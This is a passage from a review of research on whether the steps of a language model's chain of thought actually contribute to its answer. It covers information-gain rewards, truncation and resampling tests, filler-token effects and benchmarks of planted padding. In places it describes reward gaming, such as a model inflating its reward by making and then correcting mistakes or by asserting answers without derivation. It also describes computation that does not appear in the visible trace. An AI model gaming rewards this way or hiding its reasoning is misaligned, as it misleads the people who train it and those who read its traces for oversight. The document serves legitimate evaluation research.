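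In *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026) use information to label steps as good or bad, then train a process reward model on the labels. They measure gain from the start of the trace instead of from the previous step. Step 3 of the pen trace then scores 1.4 bits, the same as the multiplication, because the reader's probability is still 0.80. The label shows whether the trace is heading toward the correct answer at that point, not whether the latest step helped. This works for picking the best of several solutions, which is their purpose, but it can't identify padding.

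They found that plain gain works poorly when answers are long, as in programming. A correct program and a faulty one may differ by a single token, so a trace that leads to the faulty program also raises the probability of the correct one. They therefore sample many answers, sort them into correct and incorrect, and track how much more probable the top correct answer is than the top incorrect one. Labeling this way took about a seventh as many tokens as OmegaPRM, a more efficient method related to Math-Shepherd.

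The trained model chose a correct solution 62.3% of the time on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for a model trained on plain gain and 52.2% for majority voting. But an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution, reached 62.1%. The step labels helped more on physics problems from a dataset not used in training, where the trained model scored 14.7% and the outcome reward model 10.4%. Royer and colleagues did not test the labels as rewards in reinforcement learning.

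*Discovering Process–Outcome Credit in Multi-Step LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses information gain as a reward, and the model being trained serves as its own reader. A step is rewarded only if it raises the likelihood of the correct answer above its highest level so far in the trace. Suppose a model writes "60 pens" and the probability of the correct answer reaches 0.80. The model then changes the 60 to 50, which lowers the probability to 0.10, and changes it back, which restores it to 0.80. If every rise were rewarded, the correction would add 3 bits, so a model could increase its reward by making mistakes and fixing them. Under the paper's rule, the correction gets no reward because the probability only returns to its earlier high.

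This rule also gives step 3 no reward, but the training procedure doesn't credit steps separately. It adds up the rewards in each trace and applies the total to every token of the reasoning, so the divisibility remark gets the same credit as the multiplication. The total is the highest level reached minus the starting level, whichever steps produced the rise. A padded trace therefore gets the same total as a short one that reaches the same level.

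With this method, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 64% to 73% on SCQ5K, an English-language test, while training on outcomes alone lowered its score to 62%. On the 2025 AIME it reached 13.3%, or four problems out of 30. But the method also trains the model to imitate its own correct solutions, and without that component the AIME score was zero. These results are therefore poor evidence that rewarding individual steps caused the improvement.

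### Steps that simply state the answer

If the pen trace opened with "The answer is 42", that sentence could gain about 1.7 bits and the multiplication and subtraction after it almost none, so the unsupported assertion would score higher than the derivation. Measuring gain toward the model's own answer, as Prasad and colleagues do, would also give a high score to "The answer is 32" in a trace that ends with 32.

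Models sometimes jump to a correct result without a valid derivation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) calls these jumps "Miracle Steps" and presents experiments linking them to shortcuts in which the model recalls the answer. A reward for information gain would encourage such jumps, because the quickest way to raise the probability of the correct answer is to write it down.

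Royer and colleagues leave out the last step when they set the threshold between good and bad labels, because that step contains the answer. This would not be enough for the pen trace, where the answer, 42, first appears in step 5. Blanking out the answer wherever it occurs before measuring the gain would be more thorough. A reader who can subtract could still get the answer from "60 − 18 = ?" but not from "The answer is ?". This method would work less well for yes-or-no questions, where a step can reveal the answer without containing "yes" or "no".

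## Does the model use the step it has written?

We can measure information gain with any model's probabilities, including those of the model that wrote the trace. Suppose we stop the pen trace after step 2, make the model answer, and find that 42 is more probable than it was after step 1. Step 2 has then informed the model that wrote it. But the model might have reached 42 without that step, from the question or from later steps. To find out how much the answer depends on a step, researchers test what happens to the answer when they alter a step, cut the trace short, have the model rewrite it from some point onward, or block the model's access to a step.

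### Altering a step and cutting the trace short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the first two tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model, whose traces averaged four sentences, and treated each sentence as a step. For early answering, they cut each trace after every sentence and asked for the answer. For the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one trace, the first model had to find 24% of 30% and correctly chose 7.2%. When the second model changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

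| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The last two columns are averages over the possible positions of a cut or mistake. They show that a trace can influence answers without improving them. Answers depend on the trace more on LogiQA than on any other set except AQuA, yet the trace raises LogiQA accuracy by only a point, and it lowers accuracy on HellaSwag.

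The effect of reasoning also depends on model size. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a larger model can often answer confidently without the trace.

A test that inserts a mistake into a step can underestimate how much the model uses that step. The model continues writing after the mistake and may correct it. If it does, its answer stays the same even though the faulty step affected what it wrote.

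### Writing the trace again, or hiding part of it

Another weakness of cutting a trace short is that a step can look useless if the model hasn't acted on it yet. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so the model first works toward 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gives 19. If we force an answer right after that sentence, the model hasn't done the conversion yet, so the decision appears useless.

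Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They have it complete the trace 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it may write something else there. They discard the restarts in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one. If p(a) is the share of the remaining restarts that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share when the original sentence stays, the importance of the sentence is

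Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose 70% of the restarts give the answer 20 and 30% give 19, but with the original sentence 10% give 20 and 90% give 19. The importance is then 0.7 × log₂ 7 + 0.3 × log₂ ⅓, or about 1.5 bits.

The two methods give high scores to different kinds of sentences. Bogdan and colleagues applied both to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged 144 sentences each. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back, had the largest effect with resampling. The pen trace shows why a calculation can score low on resampling. If the model restarts just before 5 × 12 = 60, it will almost certainly do the same multiplication again, perhaps a sentence later. The answer depends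 on the 60, but not on the model having written it at that point. Resampling measures how much the model's choice of a step matters, so it gives a low score to a step the model was bound to write.

The last intervention acts on attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens as it computes each new one. Bogdan and colleagues leave the text unchanged, block all attention to one sentence, and measure how much the model's predictions for the words of each later sentence change. This is meant to isolate direct links between sentences, whereas resampling also picks up a sentence's indirect effects. In the base-16 trace, this method links the sentence that gives the decimal value, 419,430, to the later decision to verify that value and to the sentence that confirms it.

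Masking and resampling agree only weakly about which sentences affect which. The average rank correlation is 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things and resampling is noisy. Masking also creates conditions that did not occur in the model's training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the measured change may be due to disruption alone.

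### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues combine altering a step with cutting the trace. Their steps are sentences. To alter one, a program adds or subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in it. The trace then stops right after the step, and the words "The final result is" prompt the model for an answer. Let P(y) be the probability of y, the answer that the model gives after its full trace. The researchers calculate two differences:

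- necessity = P(y) with the step intact − P(y) with the step altered, when all earlier steps are intact
- sufficiency = P(y) with the step intact − P(y) with the step altered, when the numbers in all earlier steps are altered too

The True-Thinking Score is half the sum of their absolute values:

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The next table applies this to the subtraction and the check in the pen trace, with invented probabilities for 42.

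| | Step 5: 60 − 18 = 42 | Step 6: 42 + 18 = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact, step intact | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Earlier steps intact, step altered | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Necessity | 0.60 | 0 |
| Earlier steps altered, step intact | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Earlier steps altered, step altered | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Score | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The sufficiency term is the main improvement on earlier tests. The check makes no difference while the subtraction is right, so testing necessity alone would suggest that the model doesn't use it. When the earlier numbers are wrong, an intact check can lead the model back to 42. Zhao and colleagues found that the two terms often disagree about real steps as well.

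A step is called decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that altering it shifts the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps are decorative, as are nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. High scores are rare. For a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

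A low score can mean that the model ignored the step or that it detected the alteration. The question always stays intact. If step 2 becomes 5 × 12 = 62, a competent model can detect the error and still answer 42. Error detection can't be the whole explanation for low scores, since larger models should be better at it, and they generally had higher scores.

In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks its answer. When the program turns a 1 in the check into a 4 and scrambles some exponents, the model's confidence in cot x changes by less than a billionth. But the scrambled check is nonsense that points to no other answer, so this doesn't show that the model would ignore a check that had found a real error.

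A step can also score high because it states the answer, even if it adds no inference. Zhao and colleagues report that later steps tend to score higher, and later steps often state the answer. Changing "the answer is 42" to "the answer is 44" just before the model responds will probably change the response. Step 8 of the pen trace could therefore score higher than the multiplication step.

The best evidence that the score reflects something inside the model comes from steering. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal states on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference to the model's internal state as it read altered steps it had previously ignored. On one set of competition problems, a Qwen-based model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases, apparently because it now followed the altered step. Adding a random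 change of the same size did this in 4% of cases. The reverse test, making a model disregard an altered step that had misled it, is less convincing. For a Llama model on MATH, steering restored the right answer in 54.2% of cases, but a random change did so in 47.9%.

The experiment that trained a model on traces without the low-scoring half of their steps is weaker evidence. The model's output became a third shorter on competition problems. On grade-school problems outside the training data, output fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. Training evidently changed more than the length of the traces, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing those steps.

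### When is the answer settled?

Early answering can also show where in a trace the model arrives at its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and tracked the model's confidence in its answer. They tested three open models on math, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Confidence usually jumped in a single step, which they call the commitment boundary. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's.

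These figures cover only selected traces. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The second rule also removed nearly all traces that ended in a wrong answer. They measured confidence by the first token of the answer, so they also discarded traces in which a different guess began with the same token, as 420 and 49 may both begin with "4". This rule removed about 9% of traces on average but 57% of Gemma's on the 2025 AIME.

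The remaining traces are those in which reasoning made a large difference. This selection guarantees a large total rise in confidence but not a sudden one, so the jump is a real finding about these traces. It may not hold for the excluded ones. When the model can answer a question without reasoning, the answer is available before the trace begins.

To test the boundary, the researchers changed randomly chosen numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to 5. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they corrupted 20% of the numbers after it. At 50% corruption, 27% of answers stayed the same when the changes came before the boundary and 72% when they came after.

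However, the two conditions also differ in how much of the trace was kept. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they corrupted the earlier part, but kept the whole trace when they corrupted the later part. The model often rechecks its answer in the later part, so keeping that part might have helped it recover from the earlier errors. The later part also has some effect on the answer, since corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later steps as useless. They measured only the answer that the model gives when forced, and the later text might adjust the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question.

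In their traces, sentences that open with "wait" or "but" are about as common after the boundary as before it, so the wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is settled.

### How much of the trace could the model have skipped?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, turn early answering into a redundancy ratio. If a correct trace has N steps, and k is the smallest number of opening steps after which the model gives the correct answer when forced, then

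redundancy = 1 − k / N

If the model can answer the pen problem after step 2 but not after step 1, the redundancy is 1 − 2/8 = 75%. Zhai and colleagues cut traces at blank lines and before words such as "so" and "wait", and merged fragments of fewer than 12 words into the previous step. They measured 1,880 correct traces. The table also gives the redundancy for an outside reader, GPT-4o mini, which saw the same opening steps.

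| Model | Grade-school problems | MATH-500 | MATH-500, easiest level | MATH-500, hardest level | MATH-500, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 84.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 73.1% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 93.9% | 82.6% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step of the median trace was enough. Since the shortest opening tested was one step, the ratio can't show whether that step helped or the model needed no trace at all. QwQ-32B probably needed no trace on grade-school problems, because Li and colleagues found that it solves 93.9% of such problems without one. If Qwen3 needed no trace either, that would also explain the last row of the table. Had Qwen3's opening steps contained the answer, GPT-4o mini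 should have been able to use them too, but it needed far more of the trace. Zhai and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style.

The ratio has two other biases. It counts the first correct answer even if the model would have given a wrong one a step later, so a lucky guess raises the ratio. Its maximum also depends on the trace's length, because at least one step must remain. A five-step trace can reach at most 80%, and a 50-step trace 98%. R1-Distill-7B averages 5.5 steps on grade-school problems, so its 67.5% is closer to the maximum than it looks.

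Zhai and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the excess. In their model of training, solving a problem takes K successful moves, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and only a correct answer earns a reward. They conclude that no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal. But a strategy that stops once it has K successes always earns the reward, after an average of K/p attempts (four if K is 2 and p is one half). The proof excludes this strategy by treating the number of successes as independent of when the model stops. Rewarding only correctness doesn't discourage padding, but the theorem doesn't show that it makes endless traces optimal.

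### Easy questions and hard ones

The drop in redundancy from the easiest problems to the hardest suggests that models rely more on their traces when they need them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this contrast in *Reasoning Theater*, using easy questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As each trace progressed, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by forcing the model to answer, by training a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal states), and by having another model read the text and say whether it had indicated an answer yet.

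On the easy questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the hard ones, the probe and the reader improved together. Boppana and colleagues measure the difference between their rates of improvement over the trace, where 0 means that both improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on easy questions and 0.012 on hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B, with 0.435 on easy questions and 0.227 on hard ones.

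Scalena and colleagues found, by contrast, that the model family matters more than task difficulty. The two results are easier to reconcile because Scalena and colleagues removed every question that a model could answer without reasoning, while Boppana and colleagues got their clearest cases of early certainty from questions that a model can answer by recall.

A model can also change its answer after a probe shows high confidence early in the reasoning. One question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 initially favored the Python 2 answer, and after it had gone through the options, the probe's confidence in that answer was 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and switched answers, so stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

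Changes of mind are more common in traces where the probe's confidence is not high throughout. Reconsiderations, realizations and backtracking made up 4.5% of steps in these traces, compared with 2.0% in traces where confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. The researchers found that either such a step or the internal shift could come first, depending on the model and the questions.

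### Why an unchanged answer doesn't mean an empty step

A step can have content even if changing it doesn't affect the answer in any of these tests, because the trace may contain a duplicate route to that answer. Suppose the pen trace solved the problem a second way: 18 pens are a box and a half, so three and a half boxes are left, and 3.5 × 12 = 42. Let the probability of 42 be as follows.

| What the trace contains | Probability of 42 |
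|---|---|
| both derivations | 0.99 |
| only the first | 0.97 |
| only the second | 0.97 |
| neither | 0.30 |

Deleting either derivation alone causes a drop of 0.02, so each looks dispensable, but deleting both causes a drop of 0.69. Removing every step whose individual effect is negligible would therefore remove the entire argument.

Zhai and colleagues deleted steps one at a time and found that only 205 of 11,549 deletions changed the answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on grade-school problems, none of 698 did. If a step had content only when deleting it changed the answer, those DeepSeek-R1 traces would contain no reasoning. In another test, the last 5% of QwQ-32B's traces was enough for a reader to give the correct answer every time, no doubt because the end of a trace usually states it. By the logic of the redundancy ratio, the first 95% would then be redundant, just as about the last 90% is when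 traces are truncated.

A fairer method averages a step's effect over every combination of the other steps. In the example, the first derivation adds 0.67 when it is alone and 0.02 when the second is already there, for an average of 0.345. The second derivation has the same average, so together they account for the full 0.69. This average is the Shapley value, which, as Lanham and colleagues mention, Leo Gao applied to traces in 2023. Because n steps have 2ⁿ possible combinations, one can only sample them for a trace of 144 sentences.

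The Shapley value doesn't distinguish a second derivation from a paraphrase of the first, because either can replace the original. The difference matters if the first derivation is wrong, since an independent derivation may expose an error that a paraphrase would repeat. Telling them apart requires casting doubt on the claim as well as deleting the sentence, as with the premise-removal test in informal logic. The True-Thinking Score partly does this when it alters the earlier steps, so a second derivation can score zero for necessity but above zero for sufficiency.

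Checks raise a similar difficulty. As with proof compression, a check that passes looks useless because it changes nothing, so a fair test has to include wrong subtractions as well as right ones. Scalena and colleagues' selection leaves few traces in which a late check could have corrected a wrong answer, which makes a fair test harder.

Changing numbers also can't test a step that has none, such as "Let me work out how many pens she had first." Such a step may determine everything that follows, as the thirteenth sentence did in the base-16 trace. Zhao and colleagues delete these steps instead, so their scores mix two interventions. An altered calculation gives the model wrong information, while a deleted plan leaves it free to generate its own. For multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they had GPT-5 rewrite steps to be subtly wrong, which treats all steps more alike but makes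 the result depend on which changes GPT-5 makes.

Because the model answers right after the step, a plan's score leaves out the effect of the calculations it would have led to. Resampling includes that effect but gives the calculations themselves low scores. A step that scores near zero on one of these tests may therefore score high on the other.

### Text without content that still helps

A step's effect on the answer doesn't show that the step has content, either. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with strings of dots to test whether the extra tokens alone would help, and found no gain and a slight loss on some questions. If that were true of every model, any benefit from a step would have to come from what it expresses.

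A model may still benefit from dots in place of a trace, because it performs a round of computation at every token, including a dot, and later tokens can draw on the internal results. With dots, however, it can't write down a partial result and read it back. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that models can learn to use this extra computation. With dots, their models solved two hard algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when answering directly, but learning to do so was difficult and took specially designed training.

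Later models benefit without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems without reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on were placed between the problem and the answer. The sentence explaining the filler doesn't seem to cause the gain, because accuracy was still 50.4% without it. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require linking three facts. The gain grows with the amount of filler, then levels off and eventually reverses.

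The kind of filler also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 kinds. On multiplication problems with ten worked examples in the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to nearly zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colors, partly because the words made the model abandon the short answer format of the examples. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the problems, with or without filler. Meaningless text can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it, and a drop in accuracy after someone changes a trace does not always mean that reasoning was lost.

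These results complicate any test that deletes a step, because deletion removes both the content and the room for computation. Replacing the step with filler of the same length would separate the two effects. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time with a step, 70% with dots in its place, and 60% with nothing there. The content then adds 20 percentage points and the room for computation adds 10, provided that the dots don't themselves lower accuracy. Replacing the remark that 60 is divisible by 4 with dots might not change accuracy, even if deleting it does lower accuracy. The remark would then help the model answer only by giving it room for computation, since it adds nothing to the argument.

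## Can the measures tell deliberation from padding and circular restatement?

On a real trace, nobody knows for certain which steps did any work, so a measure's verdicts are hard to check. Researchers can get around this by planting steps that they know add nothing and counting how many a measure finds. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, did this with 7,473 grade-school math problems and their human-written solutions. They call the result RIV-GSM8K. Each solution contains one of five kinds of useless text:

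- a word-for-word copy of a step
- a paraphrase of a step
- a needless split, which replaces one step with several tiny ones
- "circular reasoning" about a number already established
- an irrelevant remark that is true and fits the context

A simple program made the copies, and GPT-4o wrote the other four kinds under instructions not to advance the solution. Lee and Yu read 30 examples of each of those four. They accepted all 30 circular passages, 29 of the irrelevant remarks and 26 of the splits. The rejected splits came mainly from steps with a single operation, which GPT-4o could divide only by inventing details or revealing a later step.

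The circular category includes some text that isn't circular. In the paper's example, a step calculates that 10 adults at $8 each pay $80. The planted text divides 80 by 10 to get $8 per adult, multiplies by 10 to return to 80, then doubles the 80 and halves the result. The division is a check, like step 6 of the pen trace, because a wrong total of 90 would have given $9 instead of the known price of $8. The other operations are circular because they would return to whatever number they started from. A scorer can therefore be right to keep some of this text.

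The table shows the share of steps that each scorer kept. Lee and Yu designed CAID (Context-Aware Information Density) to find padding.

| Scorer | Copies | Paraphrases | Splits | "Circular" text | Irrelevant remarks | Human-written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% | 97% | 94–96% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 86% | 89% | 82% | 91% | 85% | 87–93% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78% | 73% | 76% | 38% | 3% | 91–96% |
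| CAID | 0% | 2% | 20% | 2% | 16% | 48–58% |

The Qwen model and ThinkPRM are process reward models, which score steps for correctness. Keeping a true but useless statement is therefore a failure only when someone uses their scores to look for padding. ThinkPRM-14B kept 91% of the circular text and 93% of the human-written steps in the same solutions, so its score hardly separates the two.

ReasonEval-34B, which also scores redundancy, rejected 97% of the irrelevant remarks and 62% of the circular text while keeping over 90% of the human-written steps. That is better than Lee and Yu's summary suggests, since it describes existing evaluators as essentially blind to inefficiency. The model misses repetition, which is the easiest kind of padding to find by comparing texts.

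### What CAID measures and what it costs

CAID needs no training of its own. It relies on a small encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It calculates four signals for each step:

- How similar is the step to the one before it? Above 0.85, where 1 means identical, CAID deletes the step.
- How similar is it to the question? Below 0.25, CAID deletes the step as off-topic.
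- How dense is it? Density is the average surprise per token, according to the old language model GPT-2, divided by the step's length. Below 0.1, CAID marks the step for merging with its neighbor.
- How far does it move the encoder's summary of the trace so far? Lee and Yu call this the semantic delta. Below 0.03, a threshold that shrinks by 5% with each step, CAID also marks the step for merging.

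A copy placed next to its original has a similarity of 1, so the perfect result on copies was guaranteed. A repetition ten steps later would not trigger the same signal. The density signal is biased against long steps, because surprise per token is already an average and CAID divides it by length again. At an average surprise of 3, every step longer than 30 tokens falls below the threshold, regardless of its content. None of the signals depends on what later steps use, so CAID cannot directly recognize an unused step.

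CAID's main drawback is that it left only about half of the human-written steps untouched, as the table's last column shows. In the test with copies, which had 1,495 planted steps and 6,829 normal ones, CAID flagged every copy but also 42.5% of the normal steps, or about 2,900. Only 34% of the roughly 4,400 flagged steps were therefore copies. Since copies made up 18% of all the steps, a flag from CAID roughly doubles the chance that a step is a copy.

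The same calculation for the circular text gives 52% for CAID and 85% for ReasonEval-34B. CAID finds more of the planted text, but a flag from ReasonEval is much better evidence that something is wrong.

Lee and Yu reply that the human-written steps are not perfectly efficient either. Of the human-written steps that CAID flagged, it marked 98.5% for merging and 1.5% for deletion. One solution, for example, calculates that 44 / 11 = 4 and then states that each child's ticket costs $4, which is close to a restatement. CAID also flags steps that describe an operation in words before carrying it out. These steps are wordy, but they can contain a calculation that the answer needs.

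### Deleting steps and rewriting them

To test whether the flagged text matters, Lee and Yu built PACE, a procedure that deletes steps or has a language model merge them, depending on how CAID classifies them. They applied it to traces by Llama-3.1-8B, removed the final answer, and had the model answer again from what remained. On the grade-school problems, PACE cut 31% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.1%. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, it cut 53% and accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.9%. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, it cut 44% and accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.6%.

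As a control, they deleted steps at random. The table gives results for the grade-school problems.

| What happened to the trace | Tokens removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 82.0% |
| PACE (deleting and rewriting) | 31% | 81.1% |
| random deletion of half the steps | 33% | 66.7% |
| deletion by similarity, relevance and density | 20% | 84.5% |
| random deletion of 30% of the steps | 21% | 76.9% |

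The 14-point gap between PACE and random deletion comes from an unfair comparison. Random deletion loses whatever a step contained, while a language model that merges two steps can keep both results in fewer words. PACE's success therefore shows that the traces were wordy, but not that the steps added nothing.

Random deletion is a fairer comparison. Deleting steps by similarity, relevance and density removed about as many tokens as deleting 30% of the steps at random, but accuracy was nearly 8 points higher. Removing only the final step lowered accuracy by just 2 points, so losing that step can't explain much of the gap. These signals do identify text that the model can answer without.

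The semantic delta does not pass this test. When Lee and Yu also deleted the steps that barely changed the encoder's summary, accuracy fell to 76.7%, 5.4 points below the full trace. This version removed 72.5% of the steps, which is hard to reconcile with the published token saving of 11%. They conclude that such steps help connect the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the encoder treats "60 are left" and "42 are left" as almost the same in meaning, although they are different results.

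### Redundancy and circular logic on harder problems

*PRMBench* used GPT-4o to add faults to correct solutions to competition problems, including redundant steps in 758 solutions and circular logic in another 758. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the whole collection and accepted over 92% of the changes.

The benchmark's score averages two F1 values, one for finding the faulty steps and one for recognizing the sound ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the redundancy set, about 2 steps out of 15 are faulty. A scorer that approved every step would have an F1 of about 93 on the sound steps and 0 on the faulty ones, for a score of about 46. On circular logic, it would score about 42. These figures are a useful baseline because many process reward models approve nearly everything. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the benchmark's sound steps but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

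Two later papers report improvements. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) retrained the Qwen model on 12,000 pairs of examples to make it less likely to approve steps. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that judges each step using the steps that follow it and the model's own earlier verdicts.

| Scorer | Redundancy | Circular logic |
|---|---|---|
| people | 80.2 | 81.7 |
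| approving every step (calculated) | about 46 | about 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| the same model, retrained | 52.5 | 63.2 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 54.8 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 |
| GPRM-14B | 69.5 | 64.8 |

ReasonEval-34B was good at rejecting the circular text in RIV-GSM8K, but here it scores not far above the floor. Success on one set of planted steps evidently doesn't carry over to another.

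It makes sense for GPRM to use later steps when judging redundancy, because whether a step goes unused depends on what comes after it. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of looking ahead only for errors, where it cut the share of cases in which the model flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They give the example of a detour that looks like a mistake until a later step uses it. GPRM is still more than 10 points below people on redundancy and about 17 below on circular logic.

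*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer general-purpose models a similar test in medicine. It planted 14 kinds of fault in medical reasoning and had 86 physicians review the results. On traces with redundant steps, GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.0. On traces with circular arguments, they scored 75.4 and 73.6. Nine such models averaged 64.5 on redundancy, lower than on any other fault. The scores cover every step in a trace, and a trace can contain several kinds of fault, so they don't isolate redundancy. They are also limited by the physicians' imperfect agreement on which steps were faulty, which had a kappa of 0.69, similar to what annotators reached on support links in student essays.

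A scorer can be good at choosing among solutions without being able to detect padding. Math-Shepherd scored only 47.0 overall on *PRMBench*, the lowest of the process reward models tested. But when picking the best of eight solutions, it was right 74.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than the Qwen model (73.4%).

### How planted padding differs from what models write

GPT-4o wrote the planted steps after the rest of the solution already existed, so no later step can have depended on them. When a model repeats itself in its own trace, however, the next step may draw on the repetition. A measure can therefore find every planted repetition and still be wrong about repetitions that a model used in its later steps.

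Measures may also detect planted text by its style. In RIV-GSM8K, a human-written step can be as terse as "Adults = 10 * 8 = 80", while GPT-4o's irrelevant remarks are about family outings and the elegance of the problem. The medical benchmark offers some indirect evidence. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on it found 81% of the faulty steps in traces based on experts' writing but only 69% in machine-written ones, perhaps because machine-written errors stand out more among human sentences. Of six models not trained on the benchmark, four showed the same pattern and two showed the reverse.

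Real padding is also much longer. Zhai and colleagues describe a trace by DeepSeek-R1 in which the first of 86 steps was enough for the right answer. In the other 85, the model derived the same result in a dozen ways, considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm or base 10, tried another reading of the problem, and returned to the original answer. In another trace, about seating people around a table, 140 steps followed the one that was enough. They included a second count by a different method, a test on a smaller table, and several rounds of "let me check one more time".

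Zhai and colleagues call the seating trace an example of circular self-reflection, but much of it is not circular in the logician's sense, because a second method and a smaller test case can both expose a mistake. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) uses the term for a self-reinforcing loop in which a model gets stuck and cannot backtrack. Such loops are common in high-precision arithmetic and recursive problems, and a detector of planted circular text may be useless against them. Step 7 of the pen trace, which gives "42 are left" as a reason for itself, differs from both phenomena.

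Planted padding can still be useful for training. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes a program that halts a model when its steps become redundant. When the program used an off-the-shelf encoder to detect redundancy, average accuracy fell by 3.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the threshold. After the researchers fine-tuned the encoder, partly on redundant steps written by GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the off-the-shelf encoder also cut more text (42% of tokens compared with 28%), but changing its threshold didn't close the gap. This counts against CAID, since two of its four signals compare texts with an off-the-shelf encoder and a third tracks the same encoder's summary.

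### Do the measures agree with one another?

Measures sometimes score the same text in opposite ways. In the planted passage about the adults' tickets, the emptiest step doubles 80 to get 160. *CoTJudger* could count that step as a contribution because it tends to credit any step with a new intermediate result.

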